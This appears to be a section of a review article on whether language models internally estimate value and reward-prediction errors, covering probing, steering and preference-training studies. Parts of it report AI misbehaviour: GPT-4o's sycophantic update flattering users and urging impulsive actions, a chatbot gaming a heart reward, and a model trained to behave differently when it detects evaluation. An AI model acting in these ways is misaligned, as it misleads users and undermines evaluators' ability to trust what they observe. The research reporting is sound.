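In the second task, Llama read about an agent walking through a 5 × 5 grid. The agent lost one point for each step and gained one for reaching the goal. Fifty separate Q-learning programs chose the moves, and Llama only had to predict them. The prompt addressed the agent as "you", but Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with the programs' TD errors. If the features represent TD errors, as they seem to, a language model can track how outcomes compare with the expectations of an agent in the text, even when the model makes none of the choices itself.

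Llama's predictions got worse when the researchers kept the moves the same but made the rewards random, so it was using the rewards and not just memorising sequences of moves. Llama also learned to predict moves on a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting point in each episode, where the look-up model did no better than chance.

The features matched TD error more closely than in the two-step game. The researchers picked four from layer 40 onward, each with a correlation of at least 0.75. Setting all four to zero clearly worsened Llama's predictions, while doing the same to four control features had little effect. But in this task the TD error was an average over the entire transcript so far. Such an average changes slowly, so a feature that only tracked progress through the transcript might also match it quite well.

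There are also ways to find a goal without estimating value. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to choose the best move in unfamiliar 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes, given a record of earlier exploration. In the grids, it performed almost perfectly after encountering the reward once, far better than Q-learning programs given the same record. A probe could read value from its activations with high accuracy, which would normally count as evidence for a value estimate, but the probe was even more accurate at reading a version of value based on straight-line distance to the goal. The network seemed to compute its position and the angle to the goal, then move in that direction.

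In the branching mazes, a probe could recover value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network through the maze. The network instead marked the remembered steps that lay on the path from the entrance to the goal. When it reached a state on that path, it looked up the correct turn, and otherwise it backed up.

This small network learned from examples of correct moves, so it had no particular reason to estimate value, and Llama may work differently. Still, none of the rival models that Demircan and colleagues tested uses geometry, so geometry could explain their grid results on Q-values. The TD errors are harder to explain by distance alone, because they should shrink as the walker learns while the distances stay the same.

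Language models can also learn from scores outside games. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), models received their earlier answers with a numerical score for each, and their later answers improved. One of the tasks was creative writing, with scores of 1 or 10. Many attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) in Qwen3-32B put more weight on high-scoring answers, and others put more weight on low-scoring ones. This is a response to the reward itself. To show a prediction error, the researchers would also have needed to vary the score the model expected. Xu and colleagues report TD-like signals during ordinary problem solving, where the text contains no scores.

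### Prediction errors without any reward

The third task, the random walk without scores, had 401 steps among 15 everyday words, such as "cake", "horse" and "wall". Llama predicted each next word. The words formed three groups of five, with a few links between the groups. Each word had four neighbours, so even with perfect knowledge of the network, a model would be right only 25% of the time, and Llama was right 24.3% of the time.

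TD learning can solve this task by estimating future visits. For any two words s and x, let M(s, x) be the discounted number of visits to x that the walk can expect to make from s onward. Neuroscientists and reinforcement learning researchers call this table the successor representation. When the walk moves from s to s′, the TD error for x is

δ(x) = [1 if s is x, otherwise 0] + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)

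Suppose M("cake", "wall") is 0.5, M("horse", "wall") is 2, and γ is 0.9. A step from "cake" to "horse" then produces an error for "wall" of 0 + 1.8 − 0.5 = +1.3. This means only that "wall" is likely to come up more often than expected, not that anything good or bad has happened.

Demircan and colleagues found features in Llama that matched these TD errors with a correlation of up to 0.60. For a measure of surprise based on counts of which words had followed which, the correlation reached 0.18. Features also matched the successor representation (0.62) better than they matched the table of one-step transition probabilities (0.49). This is evidence against ordinary next-word surprise as the explanation, but the comparison may favour TD errors because they were again averaged over the whole walk, while surprise was defined for a single step.

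Removing the best-matching feature in layer 64 lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, still far above the 6.7% expected from guessing among the 15 words. Features that matched TD errors reappeared within a few layers, so other parts of the network can probably rebuild the signal. The match with the successor representation did not recover as well.

Demircan and colleagues suggest that estimating visits many steps ahead helps a next-word predictor build a more general model of its surroundings. Llama appeared to learn more than the task required. From about layer 20 onward, a probe could pick out the words that linked one group to another, although knowing which words these are does not help predict the next word.

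Even if a feature behaves like a TD error and removing it hurts performance, it may track only how often certain words are likely to come up, so those two findings wouldn't show that it tracks approval.

Researchers also disagree about how language models do tasks like this one. Park, Lee and colleagues, in *ICLR* (2025), gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on grids, rings and other networks of unrelated words. As the walks got longer, the model's internal vectors for the words became arranged like the network, which suggested that the model had learned a map and was using it. Arditi offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that copies from earlier text. If "horse" followed "cake" before, the circuit predicts "horse" the next time "cake" appears. On a random walk, this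 copying always gives a valid neighbour without a map. Removing these heads substantially worsened performance.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms are at work. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, Llama-3.1-8B represented both layouts at once, in separate directions of its activations. They would expect pure copying to produce a single blend instead. They also replaced late activations from a ring text with activations from a grid text that ended on the same word. The model then favoured grid neighbours, even ones that had never been adjacent in the ring text. This is weaker evidence because the late activations from the grid text may already have contained the copied prediction. The steering experiment is better evidence, since adding the average difference between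 grid and ring activations moved the model's preferences about 45% of the way from ring to grid, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often build a representation of the network as they read but have trouble applying it to a later request. Demircan and colleagues say induction heads might also produce the TD-like features in Llama 3 70B, but they leave the question to future work.

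## Do language models estimate how well they are doing?

The text of Llama's games included a score, but most requests to a language model don't. A model working through a mathematics problem gets no points along the way and usually isn't told whether its answer was right. Two studies from 2026 looked for value estimates in this setting. Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed and whether its latest step had helped. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used a guessing game to find a single direction in the activations. Both studies found signals that roughly track how well the model is likely to do. The evidence that models compute a prediction error is weaker. It is also unclear what kind of success Jiang and colleagues' direction represents, because the user in their game always approves of a correct guess.

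### Predicting success before the answer begins

Xu and colleagues' value probe is a small network that reads the residual stream at one layer and outputs a number. They trained it by TD learning on a model's own answers, with almost no discounting and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then applied it to new questions at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

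They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a random question the model gets right than to a random one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

To find out how much of the vector the probe needed, Xu and colleagues summed the absolute values of the weights connecting each entry to the probe's first layer. They then removed the entries with the smallest sums and left the other weights as they were. AUROC hardly changed, even with 99% of the entries removed. They call the remaining entries value neurons, though these are dimensions of the residual stream, not neurons in a feed-forward block.

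The entries are largely the same for different kinds of questions. In one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, more than 60% of the entries in the top 1% for either grade-school mathematics or science questions were in the top 1% for both. Many entries also seem to be in place before reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 28% of the entries in the top 1% either before or after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers were in the top 1% both times, compared with 0.5% expected by chance.

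The predictions are only modestly accurate. Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, the value neurons reached an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.52 for asking a model to rate its own confidence and 0.62 for using the length of the question alone. In the smallest model, question length beat the value neurons on both sets. The comparison also slightly favours the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues used the amount of pruning that worked best. At the end of an answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

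Question length presumably does so well because it reflects difficulty, and a probe that reads only the prompt may also be detecting difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this on competition problems with both students' results and models' success rates. Before the answer began, linear probes could rank the problems by human difficulty (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than by the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the probes' estimates of model difficulty predicted failures better than the human scores did, so the activations contain information specific to the model. This information gets harder to read when a model reasons for longer. On other mathematics problems, more reasoning raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.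 A non-linear probe still reached 0.76.

Other researchers have tried to rule out simpler explanations, such as prompt length and question difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict whether a program will pass its tests even after the researchers subtract the linear effect of prompt length from the activations. A stricter check compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Difficulty is then equal, so telling the answers apart is better evidence that the model estimates how well its current attempt is going. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little to a difficulty measure in comparisons across questions, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

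Probes also predict correctness better after the model has answered. In *HARISSA* (2026), AUROC on medical exam questions rose from 0.63 before the answer to 0.83 after it. But a finished answer also contains more superficial clues to whether it is correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes on the activations did.

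Their main experiment avoids this problem by requiring a one-word answer. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe still separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89, but "yes" always scored higher. A model can therefore contain a good assessment of an answer that its output doesn't reflect.

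### Removing the value neurons

When Xu and colleagues zeroed the value neurons, the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random entries left accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.6%. The drop varied a lot by layer, with accuracy at 37.0% when they zeroed value neurons in layer 2 and 1.2% in layer 5.

Most language models have a few entries or activations with extreme values, and removing them can greatly harm the model regardless of what information they carry. The researchers therefore compared the value neurons with several known outliers of this kind, all in layer 2.

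| Set to zero | MATH500 | Grade-school mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |
| "Rogue dimensions" (entries that dominate comparisons between vectors) | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| "Massive activations" (a few extremely large values) | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |

The value neurons clearly matter more than these outliers, but it is less clear that they matter because they carry value. A model that had only lost its estimate of how well it was doing should still solve some easy problems, because a short calculation doesn't require that estimate. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage. The value neurons may also carry other information that the model needs for mathematics, and zeroing them would remove that too.

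A gentler test would shift the value neurons toward their usual level in successful or failing attempts and check whether the model then persists or changes its approach. Xu and colleagues suggest such targeted steering as a next step. The controls above only partly address large activations as a possible confound, and Xu and colleagues add that the probe may not be stable from one sample of answers to another. They say an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

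### Prediction errors between paragraphs

Xu and colleagues' other probe predicts TD errors as an answer unfolds. To produce its targets, they stopped the answer at each paragraph boundary, had the model complete it repeatedly, and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. If 3 out of 10 completions succeed from the start of a paragraph and 8 out of 10 succeed from its end, the paragraph has a TD error of about +0.5. This is a sensible way to measure progress because it relies on the model's actual completions rather than another probe's predictions.

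The researchers kept only errors larger than 0.3 in either direction. They averaged the activations over each paragraph and trained the probe to predict the error from these averages. Pruning again left the results much the same. They call the remaining entries "dopamine neurons".

The match with TD error is fairly weak. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers, so the predictions account for less than a tenth of the variation in rank. The researchers tried four cutoffs, and the cutoff of 0.3 gave the highest correlation. With a cutoff of 0.1, the correlation was 0.15.

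Individual examples look more impressive. Xu and colleagues follow entry 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model. In one problem that the model seemed likely to fail, the entry spiked around the 200th token, where the model derived a key result, and the final answer was right. In another, which started well, the entry dipped between the 300th and 400th tokens, where the model made a mistake. The same entry was among the dopamine neurons on two sets of problems, which is somewhat reassuring, but single units chosen for their striking responses often show weaker effects on new data. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited other parallels between language models and brains in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* The most selective neurons in that audit had a selectivity score of about 6 on the data used to choose them and about 2 on fresh data.

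It is also hard to tell whether a probe is tracking the prediction error or just the value. A rise of more than 0.3 must end above 0.3, and a fall of more than 0.3 must end below 0.7, so among the paragraphs that Xu and colleagues kept, those with positive errors will tend to end at higher values than those with negative errors. A probe that tracked only the new value would therefore still correlate with the error. One could separate the two by comparing paragraphs that end at the same value but start from different ones. If two paragraphs both end with an 80% chance of success, but one started at 40% and the other at 80%, only the first should have a large prediction error.

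The same problem affects the most practical result. Xu and colleagues had a model write four candidates for each next paragraph, scored them with the dopamine probe, and continued from the highest-scoring one. Across three models, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when choosing among the candidates at random and 67.3% when choosing by the model's own estimate that a candidate was right. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 90.7% to 94.4%. The probe evidently picks out good steps, but an accurate value probe would make the same choices. All four candidates start from the same point, so V(s) is the same for each, and the candidate with the largest TD error also has the highest new value.

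Before training the dopamine probe, the researchers rescaled each entry using that entry's average and spread across the whole answer. The probe's reading for an early paragraph therefore depends partly on text the model had not yet written. The reading can help describe a finished answer, but the model could not have computed that exact number while writing the paragraph.

Xu and colleagues also tried to show that the dopamine neurons depend on the value neurons. When they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, the peaks and troughs of entry 1517 moved, while zeroing a random 20% made little difference. But zeroing just 1% of the value neurons severely impaired the smaller model's performance on mathematics, so zeroing 20% might disturb almost any later signal. They have reasonable evidence that activations contain information about expected success, but it remains unclear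 whether any part of the network uses that information to compute a prediction error.

### A direction from a guessing game

In Jiang and colleagues' game, a player receives a paragraph and must rewrite it to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash or mentioning a precious metal. After each attempt, the user replies with only +1 or −1. The player has up to five attempts before moving on to a new paragraph with the same rule.

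Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote 300 of these games in the style of Qwen3-8B, using 50 different rules. In each one, the player works out the rule at some point between the second and sixth paragraphs, and from then on satisfies it at the first attempt. The researchers ran the transcripts through Qwen3-8B and computed the direction

v = average over games of (mean h after − mean h before)

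where h is the residual stream at one layer. "Before" and "after" refer to the tokens on either side of the one that satisfies the rule, in the first paragraph following the discovery. In one example, the rule is to include a dash and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The calculation takes the average activations for the words after the dash and subtracts the average for the words before it.

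To measure the value of any other text, the researchers take the cosine between v and the activations at each token, then average the cosines. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The user has not yet replied to this paragraph at either point, but at the dash the player has now done something that should earn +1. The direction is therefore built to capture an expectation of success rather than a response to feedback. This makes it a candidate for value but not for prediction error, because nothing in its construction compares an outcome with an earlier expectation.

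On games with 25 new rules, the direction separated the tokens before and after the key token with an AUROC above 0.95 in layers 21 and 22, which shows that it does not depend on particular rules. This result alone does not show that the direction represents value, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, and a direction that tracked only position would separate them too. Among the output tokens that the direction promotes, Jiang and colleagues point to encouraging ones, including Chinese words for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission". The better evidence comes from tasks unrelated to the game.

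### Confidence, backtracking and code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 455 questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and then asked it whether each answer was correct. Readings along the value axis were higher when they filled in "yes" as the model's reply than when they filled in "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just respond to the word "yes". Readings taken just before the reply also distinguished the questions on which the model usually said it was right from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. These results link the axis to the model's stated confidence, which can differ from its accuracy.

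Activations were lower along the axis, on average, in answers where the model backtracked with phrases like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", and they dropped sharply just before it backtracked. The researchers steered along the axis to test whether it influences behaviour. Pushing the activations toward high value made the model backtrack less and say more often that its answer was right, and pushing them toward low value did the reverse. On coding problems, high-value steering produced shorter programs with fewer comments and fewer type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. Low-value steering produced long, rambling comments.

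The axis tracks the quality of code less cleanly. Jiang and colleagues compared working solutions to 225 coding problems with versions damaged in four ways. Shuffling the lines lowered the reading most, by about one standard deviation, and replacing the variable names with single letters lowered it by 0.69. Real bugs and syntax errors had smaller effects. But renaming variables should not stop a program from working, so an estimate of correctness alone should fall more for the bugs. The axis may partly reflect how orderly the code looks, or how much it resembles what the model would write.

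Steering experiments in larger models fit the idea that confidence controls backtracking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters. These models often kept checking after finding an answer. In about 87% of their responses, they proposed only one distinct answer but typically stated it five to nine times. The researchers asked for a confidence rating after each proposal and computed the average difference in activations between high and low ratings. Steering toward high confidence partway through a response reduced further proposals by about four and length by about 1,300 tokens, while steering toward low confidence added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Neither kind of steering changed accuracy much.

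Cheng and colleagues also built a direction from the difference between final proposals and proposals the model went on to question. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did, but had much less effect on stated confidence. This suggests that confidence is more general and that backtracking is one of its effects. The confidence direction also didn't require a user who approves or disapproves, so an effect on backtracking is weak evidence that a direction has anything to do with approval.

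Jiang and colleagues note that their results agree with those for the functional welfare axis of Han, Chalmers and Izmailov. Steering along this axis also affects backtracking and stated confidence.

### Teaching a model to prefer "grapefruit"

A value estimate should change when training changes what earns reward. Jiang and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer one arbitrary word each, such as "grapefruit", when asked to pick from a short list. The training objective did not include the value axis.

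After training, the models picked their preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers then inserted each option as the model's reply and measured its reading on the axis. The preferred word had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, up from a near-chance 21%, and this rate rose in 44 of the 50 models. Ten more models learned to avoid a word, and that word had the lowest reading in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

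These shifts are real but small compared with the change in behaviour. The model nearly always picked the preferred word, but in most trials that word still did not have the highest reading on the axis. The axis therefore can't be the main thing that determines the choice. It may instead register, after the choice is made, that the model has given the kind of answer training favoured.

The effect spread beyond the training task. In ordinary sentences, the preferred words gained about 25 times as much value as control words did. The researchers also asked 20 of the models for programs whose names included the preferred word. These programs had fewer lines, comments and type hints than before training, as they do under high-value steering. Control words made little difference, and models that had learned to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it. A word irrelevant to a programming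 problem can apparently make a model behave as if the problem were going well.

Ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers also changed readings along the axis. After a model trained on grade-school mathematics or science questions, its readings rose on correct answers to new questions of the same kind, but not on a set of harder mathematics problems it had not trained on. A measure of confidence should change this way as a model gets more practice in one area.

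### Success or approval?

In the guessing game, the user approves of a paragraph exactly when it satisfies the rule, so a reward of +1 means both. Jiang and colleagues describe the reward as the user's approval, but they interpret the axis as an estimate of whether the model is on the right track. A direction built from this game could represent expected success, expected approval or a mixture of the two.

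The mathematics results don't show whether the model is estimating correctness or approval. No user reacts to the AIME answers, but a model could still estimate whether a reader would accept them, and for a mathematics problem this would nearly always agree with an estimate of correctness. The two estimates should differ when the audience is wrong. If a user insists that 17 × 6 is 112, agreeing should have low expected success and high expected approval. The word-preference experiment comes a little closer to separating them. "Grapefruit" is no more correct than "accordion" and gained value only because training favoured it, so the axis can follow an arbitrary preference, though no user in the conversation had expressed one.

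It is also unclear whether Xu and colleagues' value neurons track correctness or expected reward. The labels mark answers as correct or incorrect, with no user involved. But several of the models had been through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, so for those models the probability of being correct was also the expected score from the training grader. Xu and colleagues have not tested their method on open-ended writing, where there is often no correct answer and approval may be the only thing to predict.

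In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues describe another direction, the boundary axis, which they think may be closer to approval. It is the difference between activations in the first paragraph after the discovery and those in the discovery paragraph. Both paragraphs satisfy the rule, but the player doesn't receive a +1 for doing so until after the discovery paragraph.

The researchers compared the two axes in ten of the word-preference models. Readings on both axes rose for the preferred word in the model's own reply. In the list of options in the user's message, the boundary reading also rose for the preferred word, but the value reading barely changed (the preferred word had the highest value reading in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after). Steering gave a similar result in the original model. Pushing an option in the user's message along the boundary axis raised the rate at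 which the model picked it from 37.7% to 44.1%, while pushing it along the value axis did not raise the rate.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary axis probably represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval, and that the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing. If so, Qwen3-8B separately represents two quantities that the game could not separate. The distinction between the axes is well supported, but the link to approval is much less certain, because by the later paragraph the player has not only received approval but also confirmed the rule and moved one turn further into the game. A model can also represent an option as attractive without representing anyone who would approve of it.

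Readings on the value axis also vary across ordinary requests. The researchers measured them on about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, just before Qwen3-8B would have begun its reply. In the quarter of prompts with the highest readings, 33% asked the model to extract information from a text, compared with 0% in the lowest quarter. Open-ended requests made up 54% of the highest quarter and 72% of the lowest. Politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, were most common among prompts with low readings.

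Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the model is more confident about narrow, well-defined tasks. A signal that tracked expected approval would produce much the same ranking, because few people object to a correctly extracted number, while almost any answer about Taiwan will displease some people. They found no such pattern in the base model, the version that had only learned to predict text, and infer that later training created the pattern. But they measured the base model along the direction they had found in the trained model, so the base model could have similar information in another direction.

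Their last case involves graders directly. Other researchers had trained Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a company that evaluates AI models, and had also trained it to write type hints during evaluation but not in normal use. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for the original Nemotron model from the same guessing game, then gave both versions 50 coding questions. The instructions mentioned access to Wood Labs in some prompts and an ordinary deployment in others. The original model's readings were about the same in both settings, but the retrained model's were higher for Wood Labs, by about 0.7 standard deviations at layer 26.

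Jiang and colleagues suggest that the retrained model may associate evaluation with reward, which would make this a response to an expected grader. They also offer a simpler explanation, that evaluations have clearer criteria for success. Training had taught the model to write type hints for Wood Labs but had given it no equivalent task for ordinary users, so it could be more confident about the task without estimating what the evaluator will think.

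## How could training tie these estimates to human approval?

A language model could come to estimate human approval in at least three ways. A model that learns to predict dialogue has to predict how the other speaker will respond. Preference training rewards answers that people are likely to rate highly. And during a conversation, the model can infer what a user likes from their comments, with no change to its weights. These are reasons to expect information about approval inside a model, but none guarantees a signal that works like value. The most direct evidence on how reward changes a model's internal signals comes from a maze task with no audience, and it suggests that training connects new goals to a good-or-bad signal the model already has.

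### Predicting the other speaker

Ordinary language-model training adds up the surprise at every token in a text, as the formula in *Thinking into the Future* (2026) shows, so the loss counts every speaker's words in the same way. In a forum thread, the model has to predict the question, the answer and any reply from the asker. That reply depends partly on how good the answer was, so a model that can tell good answers from bad ones will predict it better.

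Suppose people reply "Thanks" to 80% of helpful answers and "No" to the rest, the proportions reverse for unhelpful answers, and half of all answers are helpful. A model that can't tell helpful answers from unhelpful ones should give each word a probability of 0.5, for an average surprise of 0.69, while a model that can would average 0.50. Training therefore favours features that predict the reaction, at least by the end of the answer, where the reply is about to begin.

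This pressure may be fairly weak. In the example, predicting the reaction lowers the loss on only one word, while an answer can run to hundreds. The model also learns to predict the reactions of whoever is in the text, such as an angry customer or a flattering friend, and nothing in the loss makes one reaction preferable to another. To turn these predictions into a value estimate, the model would also have to place very different reactions on a single scale from bad to good.

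### Rewarding answers that people like

In preference training, approval is part of the reward. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the reward is 0 until the token that ends the answer. There is no discounting, so the value of a half-written answer is the average score its possible completions would get. If that score is a predicted human rating, the value is expected approval.

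*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an unusually direct measure of approval, the hearts that people can give to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which responses would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. That is impressive, although predicting averages for whole versions is easier than predicting individual reactions.

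They then used this reward model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Live users received one of three versions, which differed only in how heavily hearts were weighted during training.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
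| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% is a relative increase, from about 0.10% of responses getting a heart to 0.128%. The model became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so expected approval under this reward could differ a lot from expected correctness.

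In a better-known but less clear-cut case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

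OpenAI's checks before launch had mostly looked good. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it, as one would expect if the model had learned to please them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after the rollout.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback and memory, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode can't show how much of the change came from the ratings. Meta's experiment isolates the effect of approval better because it varied only the weight on hearts. Together they are good evidence that rewarding approval changes how models behave.

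OpenAI's account contains no evidence about internal signals. Training might make flattering phrases more likely, as it made "bye" more likely in Meta's model, without giving the model any estimate of how the user will react. Researchers have found directions linked to sycophancy in other models, but that evidence comes from those models' activations, not from user ratings.

### Where training keeps the value estimate

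Some training methods calculate expected approval, but often in a network that users never interact with. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method for preference training, a network called the critic learns to estimate value as the answer is generated. Training then makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than the critic's estimate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that the critic is usually about as large as the language model, so using one takes a lot of computation.

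The critic and the language model can also share a network. Training then puts information about value directly into activations that help produce the text, so a value signal in the finished model would be unsurprising. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of preference training, found that separate networks earned more reward. Separating them also let the critic start as a copy of the reward model, with everything that model had learned about human ratings. The ratings influenced the language model only through updates to its weights. Developers no longer need the critic after training.

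*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which trains a model without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the best answer is 0.3 above it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an answer gets the same credit, whether it belongs to a brilliant sentence or a clumsy one. The method therefore never has to estimate value partway through an answer.

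Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make models prefer words like "grapefruit". DPO has neither a critic nor a separate reward model.

A method without a critic can still make preferences easier to read from a model's activations. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small open models with six methods, then used linear probes to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. The probes did better after GRPO than on the starting models, about the same after PPO, and worse after DPO in two of the three models. PPO uses a critic and GRPO doesn't, so these results suggest that a critic isn't the main source of such information. However, the probes read finished answers, so the results don't show whether any of the models estimated approval while writing. The starting models had already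 been trained to follow instructions, and may have gained much of the preference information then.

### Value in the model's probabilities

A trained model's probabilities can contain information about value even without a critic. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this from a penalty, common in preference training, for moving too far from a reference model. The reference is usually the language model before preference training, and β is the strength of the penalty.

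Let π_ref(a|s) be the probability that the reference model gives to token a after text s, and π(a|s) the probability after training. Let Q(s, a) be any immediate reward for adding the token plus the value of the longer text. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each reference probability by e^(Q/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

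The rescaling determines the value, V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) e^(Q(s, a)/β). Dividing both sides of the first equation by π_ref and taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

The left side is how much the token's value exceeds the value at that point. The right side can be computed from the two models' probabilities alone.

For example, suppose an answer might continue with "Great" or "Actually", each with a reference probability of 0.5. Q is 0.8 for "Great" and 0.6 for "Actually", perhaps because users like enthusiasm, and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives "Great" a probability of 0.881. V(s) is 0.743, so the left side of the equation is 0.8 − 0.743, or 0.057. The right side is 0.1 × ln(0.881/0.5), which is also about 0.057.

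*TreeBoN* (2024) gives a simpler form for tokens before the end of the answer. These tokens receive no reward, so the right side equals V(s′) − V(s), which is a TD error with r = 0 and γ = 1. A researcher could therefore calculate something like a prediction error for every token of an answer without looking inside either model.

This holds exactly only if the trained model is the true optimum for the penalised reward, and real training gets close to that optimum but doesn't reach it. V is a "soft" value, meaning the expected score minus the expected penalty. In the example, the average score under the new policy is 0.776, and subtracting the penalty gives a value of 0.743. The derivation also assumes no discounting, a value of 0 once the answer has ended, and a next state that is always the old text plus the chosen token.

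Rafailov and colleagues tested this idea by using DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The log ratios changed mainly at the incorrect words, although training had only compared whole summaries. This is one hand-picked example. In a broader test, they searched for summaries with high overall probability under the trained model. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the rate at which the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones by 10 to 15%, but keeping more produced much longer and worse summaries.

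The identity does not imply that the model has a value signal in its activations. The information comes from comparing two models, and the trained one doesn't have to represent the reference probabilities. The probabilities also don't determine V(s). A model turns a score for each token into a probability, and adding the same amount to every score shifts the implied value without changing the probabilities.

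The changes in value also come only from the model's own choice of words. The identity therefore doesn't cover how the model would respond to an unexpected "thank you" from the user, since the model didn't choose those words.

### Standards set during a conversation

A user can also change what counts as a good answer while the weights stay fixed. In Jiang and colleagues' guessing game, the user's replies of +1 and −1 make a paragraph with a dash better than one without, but only for that game. Users also do this less formally in ordinary conversations. If someone has complained twice that the answers are too long, a short answer should have higher expected approval than it would with someone who keeps asking for more detail. The model can use attention to draw on those complaints when it writes its next answer.

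The game's instructions say that +1 means success and that the rule never changes, which makes the standard easy to infer. A real user may be inconsistent, or may stop replying without saying why, so the model has to infer a standard from much weaker evidence.

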